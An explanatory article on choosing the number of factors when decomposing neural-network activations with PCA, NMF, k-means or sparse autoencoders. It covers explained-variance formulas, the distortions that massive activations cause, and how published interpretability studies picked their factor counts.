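# Choosing the Number of Factors When Decomposing Neural Network Activations

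## What is a matrix decomposition of activations, and what does the number of factors set?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. One layer of an image classifier can produce tens of thousands of activations for a single photograph. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute their outputs, often reduce these activations to a few directions that a person can inspect. This practice predates the field's name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case from 1991, when Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

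The usual tool is matrix decomposition, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. The analyst normally must choose in advance how many directions the smaller tables will hold. This number, the factor count K, controls how coarse or fine the summary is.

### From a layer to a matrix

An activation matrix A contains the activations of one layer of a network, recorded over a set of inputs. Each row corresponds to one input position and each column to one neuron or channel.

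A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every location of an image, so a convolutional layer's output is a three-dimensional block with c channels at each location of an h by w grid. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, turned each grid location into a row of c numbers and stacked the rows from all the images, so n images give a matrix with n·h·w rows and c columns. For example, five images and a layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels give 980 rows and 512 columns. The decomposition ignores the order of the rows, but an analyst who keeps track of it can reshape the results into heat maps over the original images.

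For a language model, each row of the matrix corresponds to one token, a word or fragment of a word. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, ran text through models including Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 and recorded the neuron activations in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each row of their matrix holds one token's activations across all the neurons in one layer's MLP.

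The decomposition then looks for two matrices such that

$$A \approx WH.$$

If A has N rows and d columns, H has K rows and d columns, and W has N rows and K columns. Each row of H is a factor: a direction in activation space, or more concretely a pattern across the neurons. Each row of W holds the weights that mix the K factors into an approximation of the matching row of A. For the 980 × 512 matrix above, K = 5 replaces 501,760 numbers with 7,460. (The letters vary between papers. Collins and colleagues use H for the weights and W for the factors, while Shafran and colleagues put neurons down the side and tokens along the top, and write A ≈ ZY.)

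The residual, A − WH, is the part of A that the product WH does not reproduce. Its size is usually measured by the sum of its squared entries, ‖A − WH‖², which is also used to compute the explained variance ratio.

### What separates the methods

Infinitely many sets of factors give the same residual, because for any invertible K × K matrix M, the pair WM and M⁻¹H has the same product as W and H. Each method therefore adds constraints. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) presents k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as the same minimisation problem with a different constraint for each. Semi-NMF also fits this scheme.

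| Method | Weights W | Factors H |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | any sign | perpendicular, any sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | no negative entries | any sign |
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | any sign; each factor is the average of a cluster |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | computed by a trained encoder; no negative entries, few non-zero ones per row | any sign, usually more factors than neurons |

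PCA first subtracts the mean of each column. Its first component is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. The same calculation without the subtraction is the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). Fel and colleagues point out that, because of the subtraction, a pattern present in every row (a dog's head, in a collection of dog photographs) contributes little variance, so PCA may rank it low or miss it.

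In k-means, each row gets exactly one factor, the centre of its cluster. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, derived semi-NMF by keeping the k-means objective but letting the weights be any non-negative numbers, so that a row could combine several factors. Semi-NMF puts no sign constraint on the factors, so it also accepts data with negative entries. Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF because MLP activations in language models often include negative values.

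A sparse autoencoder is a small network. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of non-negative weights, and its decoder multiplies those weights by a dictionary of directions and adds a constant vector (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). Training minimises the squared residual plus a penalty on weights that are not sparse.

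### The best fit available at each K

One of these methods has a guarantee. The SVD writes A as a sum of simple pieces, each one a single direction with its weights, in order of size. The size of piece i is its singular value σᵢ. The truncated SVD keeps the first K pieces and drops the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank K lies closer to A, and the squared residual is exactly what the dropped pieces contained:

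$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(B)\le K}\|A-B\|^2=\sigma_{K+1}^2+\sigma_{K+2}^2+\dots$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Every row of WH is a mixture of the same K factors, so WH has rank K at most, whatever the constraints on W and H. NMF, semi-NMF and k-means are thus all looking for their answer inside a set whose best member the truncated SVD has already found. They can tie with it at a given K, but they cannot beat it. (For PCA the guarantee concerns the matrix after the subtraction of column means, so a fair comparison has to use the same matrix on both sides.)

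Fel and colleagues decomposed the penultimate layers of three image networks, using ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As expected, PCA had the lowest relative error on all three networks, followed by NMF and then k-means. On ResNet50, the error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means.

Semi-NMF fits the data almost as well as an unconstrained decomposition. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the best semi-NMF with K factors fits at least as well as the best unconstrained decomposition with K − 1. The construction takes the K − 1 factors of the truncated SVD and adds one more, equal to minus their sum. The K factors then sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every weight in a row doesn't change the reconstruction, and a large enough constant leaves no weight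 negative. In a small example by Ding and colleagues, a 5 × 7 matrix with two factors, the residual was 0.27940 for the SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF.

These statements describe the best solution, which the usual NMF algorithms may not find. The algorithms start from an initial W and H and improve them alternately until progress stops. The SVD reaches the global minimum, but NMF generally reaches only a local one, according to *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025). Different random starts can produce different factors.

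An SAE's dictionary size also counts directions, but it is not a rank in the theorem's sense. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The layer is 768 numbers wide, so a truncated SVD with K = 768 would reproduce its activations exactly, and the theorem's bound is already zero at the smallest dictionary size. The SAEs still leave a residual because each token may use only a few entries and the encoder has to pick them. Comparing an SAE with 10,000 entries to a PCA with "the same K" therefore makes little sense.

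### What K does to a small matrix

Take an invented layer with four neurons, and record six tokens.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| kitten | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| puppy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 is active for all the animals, neurons 2 and 3 separate cats from dogs, and neuron 4 is active for vehicles. The squared entries add up to 28. The best truncated SVD and the best NMF look like this, with each factor scaled to convenient numbers:

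| K | Factors from truncated SVD | Factors from NMF | Squared residual (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (4, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (4, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

With one factor, the decomposition leaves out the vehicles. k-means fits even worse with one factor, because that factor must be the average of all six rows, which leaves a residual of about 13.3. With two factors, the decomposition includes the vehicles, but cats and dogs share a single "animal" factor, so an analyst who stopped here could reasonably conclude that the layer does not distinguish them. A third factor separates cats from dogs and makes the fit perfect.

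At K = 4, NMF has one more factor than it needs. It can split the cat factor into (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), or it can return the four neurons themselves as the factors, which doesn't summarize the data at all. Both solutions have zero residual, so neither fits better than the other. An extra factor can also fit noise. Suppose the recording for "lorry" contained a stray 0.3 in neuron 3. The dog factor could absorb a little of it, but the three factors above would still leave a squared residual of 0.072. A fourth factor consisting of neuron 3 alone, with a weight on that one token, would remove this residual. The analyst would then have to explain a "lorry" factor produced by noise in a single activation.

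Real layers behave similarly. Collins and colleagues applied NMF to activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image network, on photographs of a gymnast. At K = 1, the factor covered most of the body. At K = 2, the midsection and limbs had separate factors, at K = 3 the arms and legs did too, and at K = 4 a factor for the balance beam appeared. They warn that this order is not guaranteed, since on some image sets the single factor at K = 1 may cover the background.

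SAEs also show splitting, but other changes occur as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues found that some directions in a larger dictionary carry information the smaller one lacked, while others split or combine directions the smaller one already had. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have one entry for each of the six properties. A larger one can lower its sparsity penalty by having an entry for each of the nine colour-shape pairs, because it then represents a blue square with one entry instead of two.

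### Why changing K can change every factor

In the SVD column of the table, increasing K adds factors and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. For example, (4, 1, 1, 0) appears at K = 1 and remains at K = 3. This is because the truncated SVD with K + 1 factors is the one with K factors plus the next. PCA has the same property, so its first five components stay the same when a sixth is added. Factors of this kind are nested. An analyst who has studied five components and wants more detail can continue from the sixth, and a poor choice of K leaves some items missing or superfluous at the end of the list.

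In NMF, adding a factor can change the existing ones. When K goes from 2 to 3, a cat factor and a dog factor replace the animal factor. The SVD could keep the animal factor and add a factor for the difference between cats and dogs, which it would add for one and subtract for the other. NMF can't do this because it doesn't allow subtraction.

In this example, the old animal factor is an average of the two new ones. Zhang, Lu and Marron (2013) showed in *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis* that a factor from a smaller NMF solution need not be any linear combination of the factors from a larger one. They fitted NMF to six points in three dimensions, and the line from the one-factor solution was at an angle of 4.96 degrees to the plane from the two-factor solution. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the angle can be far larger in higher dimensions, and activations usually have many dimensions.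 To prevent the mismatch, they modified the method to start with many factors and work downwards, forcing each smaller solution to lie within the previous one.

So with NMF, changing K changes every factor the analyst reads, including those that looked settled at a lower K. Users of NMF outside AI have the same problem. Kim, Kodani and colleagues (2026) give it as their reason for not choosing K by improved reconstruction alone in *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment*. SAEs of different sizes are trained separately, and by default the larger dictionaries don't contain the smaller ones either. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an exception in which the dictionary's initial segments are also trained to reconstruct the activations by themselves, so the large dictionary contains smaller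 ones.

### Why interpreters took up NMF, and why they want few factors

NMF is popular even though PCA gives the best possible fit and nested factors, partly because NMF is convenient. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero, so their activations are already non-negative, as NMF requires. PCA ignores that property and can reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU layer cannot produce.

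When factors and weights can take either sign, a large positive contribution from one factor may cancel a large negative one from another. Collins and colleagues argued that this makes single factors hard to interpret. In the invented layer, for example, the vector (0, 1, −1, 0) means "cat rather than dog", which doesn't describe something present in the input. With NMF, contributions can't cancel, so an analyst can treat each one as a part of the total.

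Olah and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied NMF to activations from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They flattened one layer's activations for a single image into a matrix of locations by channels. They acknowledged that the non-negativity constraint makes the resulting groups less efficient at representing the activations. But they reported from experience, without measuring it, that the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than those found without the constraint.

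They argued for a small number of groups because a display of single neurons contains tens of thousands of items, far too many to look through, and even the hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user. Summing over all channels or all locations shortens the list but loses either what the layer detected or where. Because many channels and locations are active together and others are hardly active at all, a well-chosen grouping can be short and still keep much of the content. They called this making things "human scale", and acknowledged that any grouping loses information and that fewer groups lose more. A person also has to interpret each factor from its heat map or strongest tokens, and that work grows with K. These are reasons to keep K small, but they are based on how much a person can take in and give no estimate of how many patterns the layer contains.

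## What does an explained variance ratio measure?

Keeping K small suits a person's limited attention, but it leaves out some of the layer. Most analysts use the explained variance ratio to measure how much. A ratio of 88% means that the reconstruction's squared error is 12% of the squared error from guessing the average row for every row. The average row is a weak baseline, so a high ratio can be easy to get, and how easy depends on the data as well as the decomposition. There are also at least three ways to compute the ratio.

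### Three formulas with one name

Write xₙ for row n of the activation matrix, x̂ₙ for its reconstruction and μ for the mean of all N rows. The usual formula adds up the errors and the distances from the mean before dividing:

$$\text{pooled ratio}=1-\frac{\sum_n\|x_n-\hat x_n\|^2}{\sum_n\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

Some software divides first, row by row, and then averages:

$$\text{per-sample ratio}=1-\frac1N\sum_n\frac{\|x_n-\hat x_n\|^2}{\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

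A per-dimension ratio is the average of d ratios, each calculated like the pooled ratio but on only one of the d columns. Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus the explained variance ratio, so an FVU of 0.12 means that 88% of the variance is explained.

Suppose half the rows lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and half at 4, and a decomposition leaves squared errors of 10 and 2, respectively. The pooled ratio is 1 − 12/104, or 88%. The per-sample ratio is 1 minus the average of 10/100 and 2/4, or 70%. The pooled ratio is also 1 minus an average of these fractions, but it weights each row by its squared distance from the mean, so here a distant row counts 25 times as much as a near one. The per-sample ratio weights all rows equally, but a row very close to the mean has a denominator near zero, and a single such row can pull the whole ratio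 down.

The per-dimension ratio depends on the choice of axes. For example, the distant rows might lie on one axis and the near rows on a perpendicular one, with each group on both sides of the mean and each row's error along its own axis. The ratio is then 70%. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 88%, because each new axis carries half of the variance and half of the error, even though the rows and errors are unchanged. The other two formulas give the same result before and after the rotation.

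### K-means against sparse autoencoders

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, encountered the difference between these formulas in a weekend experiment. SAEs explain most of the variance in language model activations, and he at first considered this fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. But an SAE might score just as well on data that merely falls into clusters. k-means is a way to test this, because it allows each row only one factor.

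Heimersheim took activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose layers are 512 numbers wide. The input text came in stretches of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To match the dictionary sizes of existing SAEs, Heimersheim fitted about 4,000 and about 16,000 clusters on samples of 100,000 and 1 million activations. The SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features.

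In the first version, k-means explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active entries per token matched it, which looked bad for SAEs. Josh Engels, another researcher, then tried to reproduce the k-means result on Pythia and got only 60%. He noticed that Heimersheim's code had not subtracted the mean when computing the total variance. Using that code raised Engels's own figure to 72%. Fixing the error changed Heimersheim's figures less, by 3 to 8%.

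Engels and Adam Karvonen pointed out a larger problem, which was that the k-means and SAE scores came from different formulas. Heimersheim had computed the pooled ratio for k-means, while the published SAE scores were per-sample ratios from the evaluation suite SAEBench. With the same formula for both, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance. That is comparable to SAEs of the original design but below better ones, which often exceed 90%. Engels found a similar gap on GPT-2, where 3,072 clusters explained about 87% and an SAE with 32 active entries per token explained about 95%.

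Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result is not evidence for or against SAEs, and noted that the SAEs in the comparison may have been weak. Heimersheim also tried k-means on random data and got a tentative ratio of 70–85%, but warned readers not to trust it because the code was unchecked. That ratio can't be right for noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions, because choosing one of 16,000 clusters gives only about 14 bits of information about a row, which limits the ratio to about 4% on new rows. Noise with a few dominant directions could score much higher, since clusters can cover those directions well.

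In a follow-up, Heimersheim computed both ratios for a range of SAEs. He found that the unexplained fractions were roughly proportional within a layer, though the proportion differed between layers 3 and 4. Either formula would therefore rank those SAEs in much the same order, as long as the analyst uses the same one for all of them.

### Measuring from the mean or from zero

Engels's jump from 60% to 72% came entirely from the choice of baseline. Without the subtraction, the denominator is the sum of squared entries of the matrix, which is larger than the variance:

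$$\sum_n\|x_n\|^2=\sum_n\|x_n-\mu\|^2+N\|\mu\|^2$$

The last term comes from the mean, so a factor that only reproduces the mean still raises the ratio. This can't happen with PCA, which subtracts the mean first. NMF is normally applied to the raw activations, because subtracting the mean would create negative entries, and its users often divide by the raw sum of squares too.

The invented matrix of six tokens in the previous section shows how much this can matter. The mean accounts for 14.7 of its sum of squares of 28, leaving a variance of 13.3. The single k-means factor, which is just the mean, therefore explains 52% measured from zero and nothing measured from the mean. The NMF solutions give these ratios:

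| K | Squared residual | Explained, from zero | Explained, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 93% | 85% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst who wants to explain 90% of the variance would keep two factors with one baseline and three with the other, and the third factor is the one that separates cats from dogs.

NMF users can avoid the problem without changing the decomposition by fitting NMF to the raw activations, dividing its residual by the variance around the mean, and subtracting the result from one. The mean of a non-negative matrix is itself non-negative, so the best one-factor NMF fits at least as well as the mean, and the explained variance ratio for the best solution is never below zero. This ratio is also comparable with a PCA ratio on the same rows because both have the same denominator.

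### One direction can hold most of the variance

A few dimensions that vary far more than the rest can still dominate the explained variance ratio after the mean is subtracted. Suppose one dimension has variance 900 and 99 others have variance 1 each. The first principal component explains 900/999, or 90%, of the total variance but captures none of the variance in the other 99 dimensions. Reaching 95% takes 51 components, and reaching 99% takes 91.

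Language models have activations much like this. *Massive activations* are values thousands of times larger than typical ones, found in a few dimensions at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents them in models including LLaMA2 and Mixtral. They often occur at the first token, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker placed before the text.

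Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. The square of the largest singular value equals the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. If the direction is that of the huge token itself, the sum is at least M, the token's squared length. So the top direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total, where R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. For a text with 127 tokens of length 1 and one of length 100, that is 98.7%. (This share is measured from zero.)

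They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS token. The token's activation vector was then at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, and no single direction dominated the spectrum.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to explained variance. They ran ten language models on Wikipedia articles, each cut to at most 128 tokens, and recorded activations halfway through each model in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In these middle layers, the first principal component (PC1) held 70–99.9% of the variance. They then trained SAEs with up to 64 active entries per token and computed the pooled ratio for all the variance and again for the variance outside PC1. The table shows the results for five of the models on test text.

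| Model | Share of variance on PC1 | Explained, all variance | Explained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

By the usual ratio, Qwen has the best reconstruction and Gemma the worst. Outside PC1, Qwen has the worst of the nine models they scored this way. The arithmetic behind this is short. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

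$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The reported FVU therefore understates the error on the remaining components by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁), which is about 890 for Qwen.

PCA has the same problem. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan kept PC1 and the next 64 components, which left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Counting PC1, the explained variance ratio for those 65 components would be about 98%. PC1 can still matter for prediction, though. Fixing it at its average value in Qwen raised the model's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

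Heimersheim's result may therefore have another explanation. Heimersheim used layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M with 128-token texts. Delisle and Tan found 82% of the variance on one direction at layer 3 of a version of the same model, with texts of up to 128 tokens. If Heimersheim's rows included similar outlier tokens, a few clusters placed on them could account for much of the 72–87%.

The share of variance explained by PC1 varies with depth, so ratios from different layers aren't comparable either. In Pythia-160M it was 10% at the first layer, about 93% from layer 3 to layer 5, and 6% after the final normalisation. In randomly initialised copies it stayed around 4–5% throughout, so the outliers come from training.

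A single direction can also hold most of the variance in image networks. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, PC1 held 96% of the variance across image patches, and an SAE explained 98.7%. In a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results, PC1 held 4% and an SAE explained 57%. The SAEs differed much less on the variance outside PC1, explaining 66% of it without registers and 56% with them.

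### Dropping tokens and rescaling rows

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token of each text out of the activation matrix. Delisle and Tan recomputed the share of variance on PC1 after doing so:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

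Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 and Llama but fails for the other models, because their massive activations also occur at later positions. For Gemma-2-2B, leaving out all special tokens reduced the share to 15%. Even for Llama, dropping the first token depends on the BOS marker to work. Without one, it only reduced the share from 98% to 91%.

Running the model without the BOS token is more drastic than deleting the token's row afterwards, which leaves the other activations unchanged. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), removing the BOS token from the input eliminated massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but also made the models worse at predicting text.

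The length of the texts also changes the ratio, because a longer text has a smaller proportion of first tokens. Delisle and Tan tested one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts, 93.7% on 512-token texts and 88.1% on 2,049-token texts. Of the variance outside PC1, it explained slightly more on the longest texts (82%) than on the shortest (81%), so the drop in the overall ratio doesn't mean that the SAE reconstructs long texts badly.

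An alternative to dropping tokens is row normalisation, which divides each row by its length. A massive token then counts no more than any other, but the decomposition loses all information about length. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and rescale each row in a similar way. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units and 1.03 times the total in the rescaled units.

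The ratio depends on the units in which the analyst computes it. A GPT-2 SAE trained on normalised rows, with its output converted back to the original units before scoring, still explained 99.6% of the variance overall and only 86% outside PC1, much like an SAE trained on raw rows.

Normalising can also help the fitting itself. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data look least like a bell curve. Before ICA starts, the rows are centred and rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. Large outliers disturb that step, so Liu and Han normalised each row first. With a million rows from GPT-2 Small, ICA converged on 8 of 12 layers with normalisation and 2 without it. With 100,000 rows, it converged on 7 layers either way, so normalising doesn't always help. These figures measure convergence, not explained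 variance. NMF and k-means minimise squared error, so a few huge rows can dominate their fits too.

### Rows the decomposition has not seen

An analyst usually computes the ratio on the same rows that produced the factors. With few rows, the ratio can greatly overstate how much variance the factors would explain in new data. For example, 50 rows of pure noise with 512 columns span at most 49 dimensions after PCA subtracts the mean, so 49 components explain 100% of the variance. On new rows of the same noise, those components would explain just under 10%, since they cover 49 directions out of 512.

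To compute a held-out ratio, the analyst keeps the factors fixed, fits weights for new rows and measures the residual on those rows. The new rows should come from new texts or images. Neighbouring locations in one photograph have similar activations, so holding out random locations from photographs already used in the fit makes the test too easy.

With millions of rows, the gap between the training and held-out ratios can be small. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens, and their GPT-2 SAEs left about 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained on both training and test text. For Qwen, the figures were 32% and 33%. But a held-out ratio isn't enough to choose K. Projecting new rows onto one more principal component can never increase their residual, so the PCA ratio keeps rising even on new data. Cross-validation schemes have to hide individual entries of the matrix to get around this.

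The ratio can drop sharply if the new rows include a kind of token that was left out of the fit. In another test, Delisle and Tan removed tokens more than ten times the median length from the training data. The resulting GPT-2 SAE explained 91% of the variance on ordinary tokens. On all tokens the ratio was −253%, so the SAE's squared error was about three and a half times that of guessing the mean. For Gemma-2-2B, the ratio fell from 83% to −544%.

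The choice of tokens also affects the ratio for publicly available SAEs. Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, was also trained with extremely long activations removed. Delisle and Tan scored two of these SAEs with and without the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations. Leaving those tokens out raised the ratio from −2% to 76% at layer 7 and lowered it from 77% to 67% at layer 18. A published ratio therefore means little unless the publisher also specifies which tokens were used to calculate it.

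### Fixed targets

A common way to choose K is to set a target ratio, such as 70% or 90%, and take the smallest K that reaches it. For PCA this requires only one fit, since the analyst can add up the variances in the spectrum until their share of the total reaches the target. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses such a rule to define the number of effective dimensions in a model's activations, counting the principal components needed to reach a threshold near 100%, such as 98%.

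As well as variance, that paper examines how strongly each singular vector of a trained embedding matrix relates to what it calls the underlying factors. The top 12 vectors were strongly related to these factors, and all later ones very little. This supports a count of 12 better than any percentage could, but it requires knowing what to look for, which an analyst of an ordinary language model usually doesn't.

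A variance target used on its own has every problem described above. In the nine models that Delisle and Tan scored on test text, PC1 alone explains at least 90% of the variance in six and at least 70% in eight. An analyst with a 90% target would summarise the middle layer of GPT-2 with a single factor. If the analyst excluded the first token of each text, PC1 would explain 3.9% and no later component could explain more, so the same target would require at least 24 components, and probably many more.

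Explained variance targets are easy to state in advance, which makes it harder to adjust K until the factors look good. They also allow fair comparisons when the rows, baseline and formula stay the same, as with one model at two points in its training. But 90% has no special meaning for activations. In a laboratory, a scientist can repeat a measurement, estimate how much of the variance is measurement error and aim to explain the rest. A network run twice on the same text normally produces the same activations, apart from rounding, so repetition gives no such estimate. The 10% of variance that a 90% target leaves out also comes from the network's computation, and the ratio doesn't show whether it was worth keeping.

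## How have interpretability researchers chosen the number?

None of the eight projects described here chose its number of factors by setting a variance target. Some took the number from earlier work or a software default, one judged it by eye, one used classification scores, and several gave no reason. The eight are only a sample, weighted towards NMF and image classifiers, so they show the kinds of reasons researchers give but not how common each kind is in the field.

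### Defaults for one image or one text

When Olah and colleagues argued for displays on a human scale in 2018, they also published notebooks so that others could make such displays. One notebook uses Lucid, a library for visualising neural networks, to find groups of neurons in a single image by applying NMF to one layer of GoogLeNet. At the network's usual input size, that layer has a 14 × 14 grid and 528 channels, so the matrix has 196 rows and 528 columns. The function defaults to six groups. The notebook's examples use six for a picture of a dog and a cat and five for a picture of flowers, with no reason given for either.

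The layout of the display may explain the default. Each group gets its own colour and an icon 80 pixels wide, in a figure 600 pixels wide, so six icons fit on one row but ten would not.

Ecco's *NMF* documentation describes a similar tool for language models. Ecco joins the MLP neuron activations from all the recorded layers into one matrix with a row for each token. For DistilGPT-2, a small model, the matrix has more than 18,000 columns. The default is 10 factors, which the documentation again doesn't explain. Its example uses 32, and the only comment is that this can reveal interesting patterns.

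If a text has fewer than 10 tokens, Ecco lowers K to the number of tokens. NMF can then make each token's row a separate factor and leave no residual, so it doesn't have to summarise anything. The same is true of a ten-token text at the default K of 10. Ecco also starts NMF from a fixed random seed, so a user who runs it twice gets the same factors and may wrongly conclude that they are stable.

### Concepts for one class

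Other researchers decompose a classifier's activations on many images of one class to find the parts and textures that the classifier relies on, and they call the factors concepts. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used a method known as ICE, which fits a separate NMF for each class. In ResNet50 they used the last convolutional block, whose output has a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, so a matrix built from all the images of one class would have up to about 64,000 rows.

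They tried values of K from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Each time, they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the network and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. This score, which they call fidelity, improved as K grew. With 30 or more concepts, the network lost only 2–5% of its accuracy under NMF or PCA. They suggested that an analyst could state the required accuracy and let software find settings that meet it.

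However, Zhang and colleagues did not choose their own count that way. They fitted 10 concepts per class for an experiment in which people matched highlighted image regions to concepts, and showed participants the five with the most weight in the prediction. They gave no reason for the 10 or the 5. They also used 10 for a collection of bird photographs with about 30 training images per species, so they did not adjust K to the amount of data.

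In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) cut the images into crops and averaged each crop's activations over the grid, so that each crop became one row. They used 25 concepts in all their experiments, mostly on ResNet50V2. The number appears in an appendix, where they argue that one way of calculating gradients needs less computation than another because there are far fewer concepts than pixels. That would be equally true of 10 or 50 concepts, and they gave no other reason for choosing 25.

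CRAFT makes the first choice of K less final because an analyst can split a concept that is hard to understand into sub-concepts without refitting the others. The analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights on that concept and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer. For each split, the analyst must also choose the number of sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers single crops and asked whether each fitted better with a sub-concept or with its parent. The volunteers chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

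In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted CRAFT to text classifiers. Each row of their matrix holds the activations for one excerpt, either a sentence or a whole review. For classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, they used 10 and 20 concepts on beer reviews and 20 on film reviews. For a simpler recurrent network (an LSTM) trained on film reviews, they used 5. They didn't report the size of the matrices or explain the counts, but noted that changing the count takes only a few minutes of computing.

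Their beer reviews allow a direct comparison of two counts. In 994 reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues looked for the concept that best located the marked passages and scored it by F1, which penalises both missed passages and passages wrongly identified.

| Aspect | F1 with 10 concepts | F1 with 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
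| Appearance | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| Aroma | 38.9 | 37.7 |
| Palate | 32.5 | 32.4 |
| Taste | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 45.5 | 47.0 |

Doubling K to 20 helped with appearance and slightly hurt the other three. A larger set also has more candidates for the best match, so the small rise in the average is weak evidence for choosing 20.

Their comparison of the two networks shows how an unexplained number of factors can affect a conclusion. Three concepts per class dominated the RoBERTa classifier's predictions on film reviews, and only one per class dominated the LSTM's. Jourdan and colleagues took this as a sign that the LSTM has a more basic view of the reviews. That may be right, but they used 5 factors for the LSTM and 20 for RoBERTa. With only 5 factors, NMF may have merged patterns and made the LSTM look simpler than it is. Using the same K for both networks would have helped to test this.

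Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, came closest to choosing K from a curve. They fed ICE's concepts from ResNet50 into a decision tree that sorted birds by species, and tried 5 to 30 concepts with 4 to 14 species. Both accuracy and agreement with the original network levelled off after 15 concepts, and they concluded that adding more would not improve performance. This elbow was in the classification results rather than the residual. They had already assumed 15 concepts when they set the tree's depth, so the curve supported a number they were already using.

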